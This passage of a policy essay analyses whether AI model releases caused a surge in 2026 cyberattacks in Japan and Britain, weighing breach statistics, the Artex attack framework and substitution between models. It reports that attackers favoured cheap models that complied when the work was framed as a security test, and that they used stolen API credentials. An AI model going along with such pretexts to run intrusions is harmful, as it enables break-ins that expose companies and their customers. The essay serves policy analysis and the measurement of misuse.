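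Reports per attack probably did rise, because one break-in at a supplier can affect many companies. The commission notes that a contractor and its client may both report the same incident. セカヤサAIブログ's *2026年 情報漏洩・不正アクセスTier表* (2026), an unofficial list of Japanese breaches, records a ransomware attack on the cloud host IDC Frontier on 7 October that disrupted services for 495 companies and local authorities. The list does not show how many of them reported a leak, but if half did, this attack would account for about 250 of the 830 reports. Jiji Press' *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a break-in at the software company Plaid on 13 November led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each filed a report, that attack alone would add more reports than the 2,094 the commission received between April and mid-October.

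Companies may also have become quicker to report. On 7 October the commission warned businesses about large leaks in *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表* (2026). Within days, Japan's ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space", according to *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026). The share of reports with an unknown number of victims rose from 3 per cent in April to 24 per cent in October, which might mean companies were reporting with less information. Even without those reports, the October rate would be more than seven times the spring rate.

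The table counts a breach in the month the commission heard of it, regardless of when the attack took place. The unofficial list includes unauthorised access to Rakuten Drive, a file storage service, from January until September. Some of the October reports could therefore concern attacks that predate the tools people blame for them.

A private survey by MM Research Institute avoids part of the double counting by recording breaches at the suppliers. According to Jiji Press, it found fewer than ten a month at providers of business cloud services until the summer, and 52 in November. An increase in exposed computers cannot explain such a jump. Sabin (2026) reports in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet grew by 63 per cent in nine months. That is under 6 per cent a month if growth was steady, whereas Japan's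 daily reports rose fivefold from September to October.

Attacks on Japanese companies therefore very probably increased, by an unknown amount. It is less clear how many involved AI. The commission's table does not mention AI, and *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of people using AI tools.

### What can be tied to one release

The NCSC attributes the British rise to attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attack framework is software that connects a language model to hacking tools. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents scan the target, try to break in, and adjust when something fails. Security teams developed many of these frameworks to test their own networks.

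Artex was the most prominent. Its developer put it on GitHub in August 2026, according to Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, though ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) dates the release to July. The FBI has found malicious use of Artex from at least August. Its release matches the start of the rise better than any other in 2026, but Artex is not a language model and can work with almost any language model.

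The FBI examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Attackers liked Flash because it was cheap and complied when they described the work as a security test. These copies may not be typical, since the most careful attackers are the least likely to let investigators find theirs. The finding also applies to a family of models rather than to a particular version or launch date.

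Stolen and resold access also makes a release's contribution harder to estimate. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal the credentials that companies use to pay for AI models, then using those credentials to search for more. In a developer's records, this activity would look like a legitimate customer's. Claude or GPT may therefore have contributed more than the FBI's sample suggests, but Greig does not report which models the groups accessed with the stolen credentials.

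Release dates can rule out some models as causes. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 came out too late to have caused the attacks described in the Japanese reports of early October. Fable 5.1 came out at about the right time and had looser rules on finding software flaws, but no published evidence connects it to the attacks. It could have contributed if criminals got access through resellers or opened accounts themselves.

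A release could also add to misuse less directly, if attackers use cheap models to exploit flaws that defenders found with frontier models and have only just fixed. But the NCSC says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", so such attacks were probably a small part of the rise in Britain.

The NCSC wrote both that the agents' tools gave attackers "no new capability" and that the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible if each technique is old but one person can now use many of them at once, against many more targets. Such help might score low for capability gain on Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks, even when it leads to many additional attacks.

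### The argument that fast release drives misuse

Attackers can do more damage with existing techniques if each release makes those techniques easier to use. In an alert that appears in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI says Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run several complex operations at once, and that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. The bureau links Artex to the theft of about 67,000 people's information from South Korean financial institutions. It also describes a break-in at a software supplier that led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

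Public release also helps to create the cheap models that attackers prefer, because rival companies can then distil a frontier model, as Anthropic accused Alibaba of doing. Releasing a closed model could therefore lead to misuse months later through another company's product, which no study of the closed model's own users would detect.

Defenders cannot adapt as quickly as attackers. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that AI is likely to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A hospital cannot let an agent fail repeatedly, as an attacker can, because the agent would be experimenting on the network that runs the wards.

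Withdrawing a tool may not help either. Artex's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October, but ThreatRoundup reports a count of 8,427 exposed Artex control panels between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers, and publicity about the attacks may have attracted users. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that an earlier search by the security company Censys found 1,465 computers running exposed copies.

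This argument is stronger for releases as a whole than for their speed. If a model would cause 100 attacks a month whenever it came out, a three-month delay would prevent 300 attacks, but there would be fewer attacks after release only if defenders used the delay to make repairs. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how much defenders can do with each extra month.

### The argument that new models mostly replace old tools

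An attacker who loses one model can often use another. Artex makes this especially easy because attackers can change the model behind it without learning a new tool. The NCSC names five other frameworks and notes that "different tools come and go". On this view, a popular new model takes over work that older models, ordinary software and hired criminals were already doing, so counting all of its misuse greatly overstates how much it added.

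The NCSC's evidence supports part of this. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen, and the frameworks are noisy enough to detect easily. The NCSC also considers AI unlikely to change what attackers want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). If a company leaves a password where anyone can find it, an AI agent may be only the first of several attackers who would have used it.

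New models also help defenders. An NCSC director said in Witts' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (2026) that the British government has used frontier models to uncover flaws that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find. The record rate of patches over the summer came before any comparable rise in attacks, roughly as one would expect if defenders had got the best models first.

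But a patch protects only those who install it. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. An organisation that already struggles to keep up could become less safe if attackers also learn from each update what to look for.

A more basic weakness of the substitution argument is that the substitutes are mostly other releases. Suppose attackers use ten similar models. Withdrawing any one of them would barely reduce the number of attacks, because its users would move to the other nine. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added almost no attacks, even if withdrawing all ten would halve the total.

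The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. For autumn 2026, the evidence suggests that cheap models and attack frameworks together added a substantial number of attacks, but it doesn't show that any one frontier model's release had an effect of its own. The combined effect of all models matters to a government deciding how fast the whole industry should move, while a developer deciding whether to launch next month needs to know what its own model would add.

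### Evidence that would separate the two

The two arguments lead to different predictions, some of which researchers could test without a developer's help. For example, security researchers already run decoy computers and record every attempt to break in. If they keep the decoys and the counting method the same, press coverage and reporting habits will not affect the results.

| What to measure | If the release adds misuse | If it replaces other tools |
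|---|---|---|
| Attacks on decoy computers | The total rises after the release | The total stays level while the tools change |
| Who is attacking | More newcomers with little skill | Mostly the same groups as before |
| What banned users do next | Many stop or attack less often | Most carry on with another model |
| Attacks after developers tighten safeguards | Fewer, with a higher price for stolen access | About the same number |

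None of these tests is decisive alone. Attackers may learn to avoid decoys, and a group that looks new may be an old one under another name. Tests that compare people using a model with people using existing tools would help estimate the capability gain, though laboratory volunteers do not behave exactly like criminals.

Developers could improve these estimates most by separating changes in misuse from changes in detection. For a month or two around each release, a developer could run its old and new detection systems on the same traffic and publish both counts. If the old system found 200 cases a week throughout while the new one found 300, the extra 100 would reflect better detection. The developer would have to run this comparison at the time, because it may delete the records later.

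A developer could also publish the number of users with access to each model, the dates of any classifier changes, and the results of the judged samples of blocked and unblocked sessions. The most useful figure for measuring substitution would be how many of the accounts it bans on a new model had already been misusing an older one. Movement between companies is harder to track. An independent body could match coded account details from several developers and publish only totals, but this would still miss attackers who use stolen accounts.

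For open-weight models, part of this information would have to come from hosting companies, and nobody could collect it from private copies. Investigators of individual attacks can sometimes recover the missing details, as the FBI did with Artex. Breach report forms could include fields for when the attack happened, whether it came through a supplier, and any evidence of a particular AI model or framework. If every company affected by the same break-in reported the same case number, Japan's commission could count the attack on Plaid once instead of up to 2,200 times.
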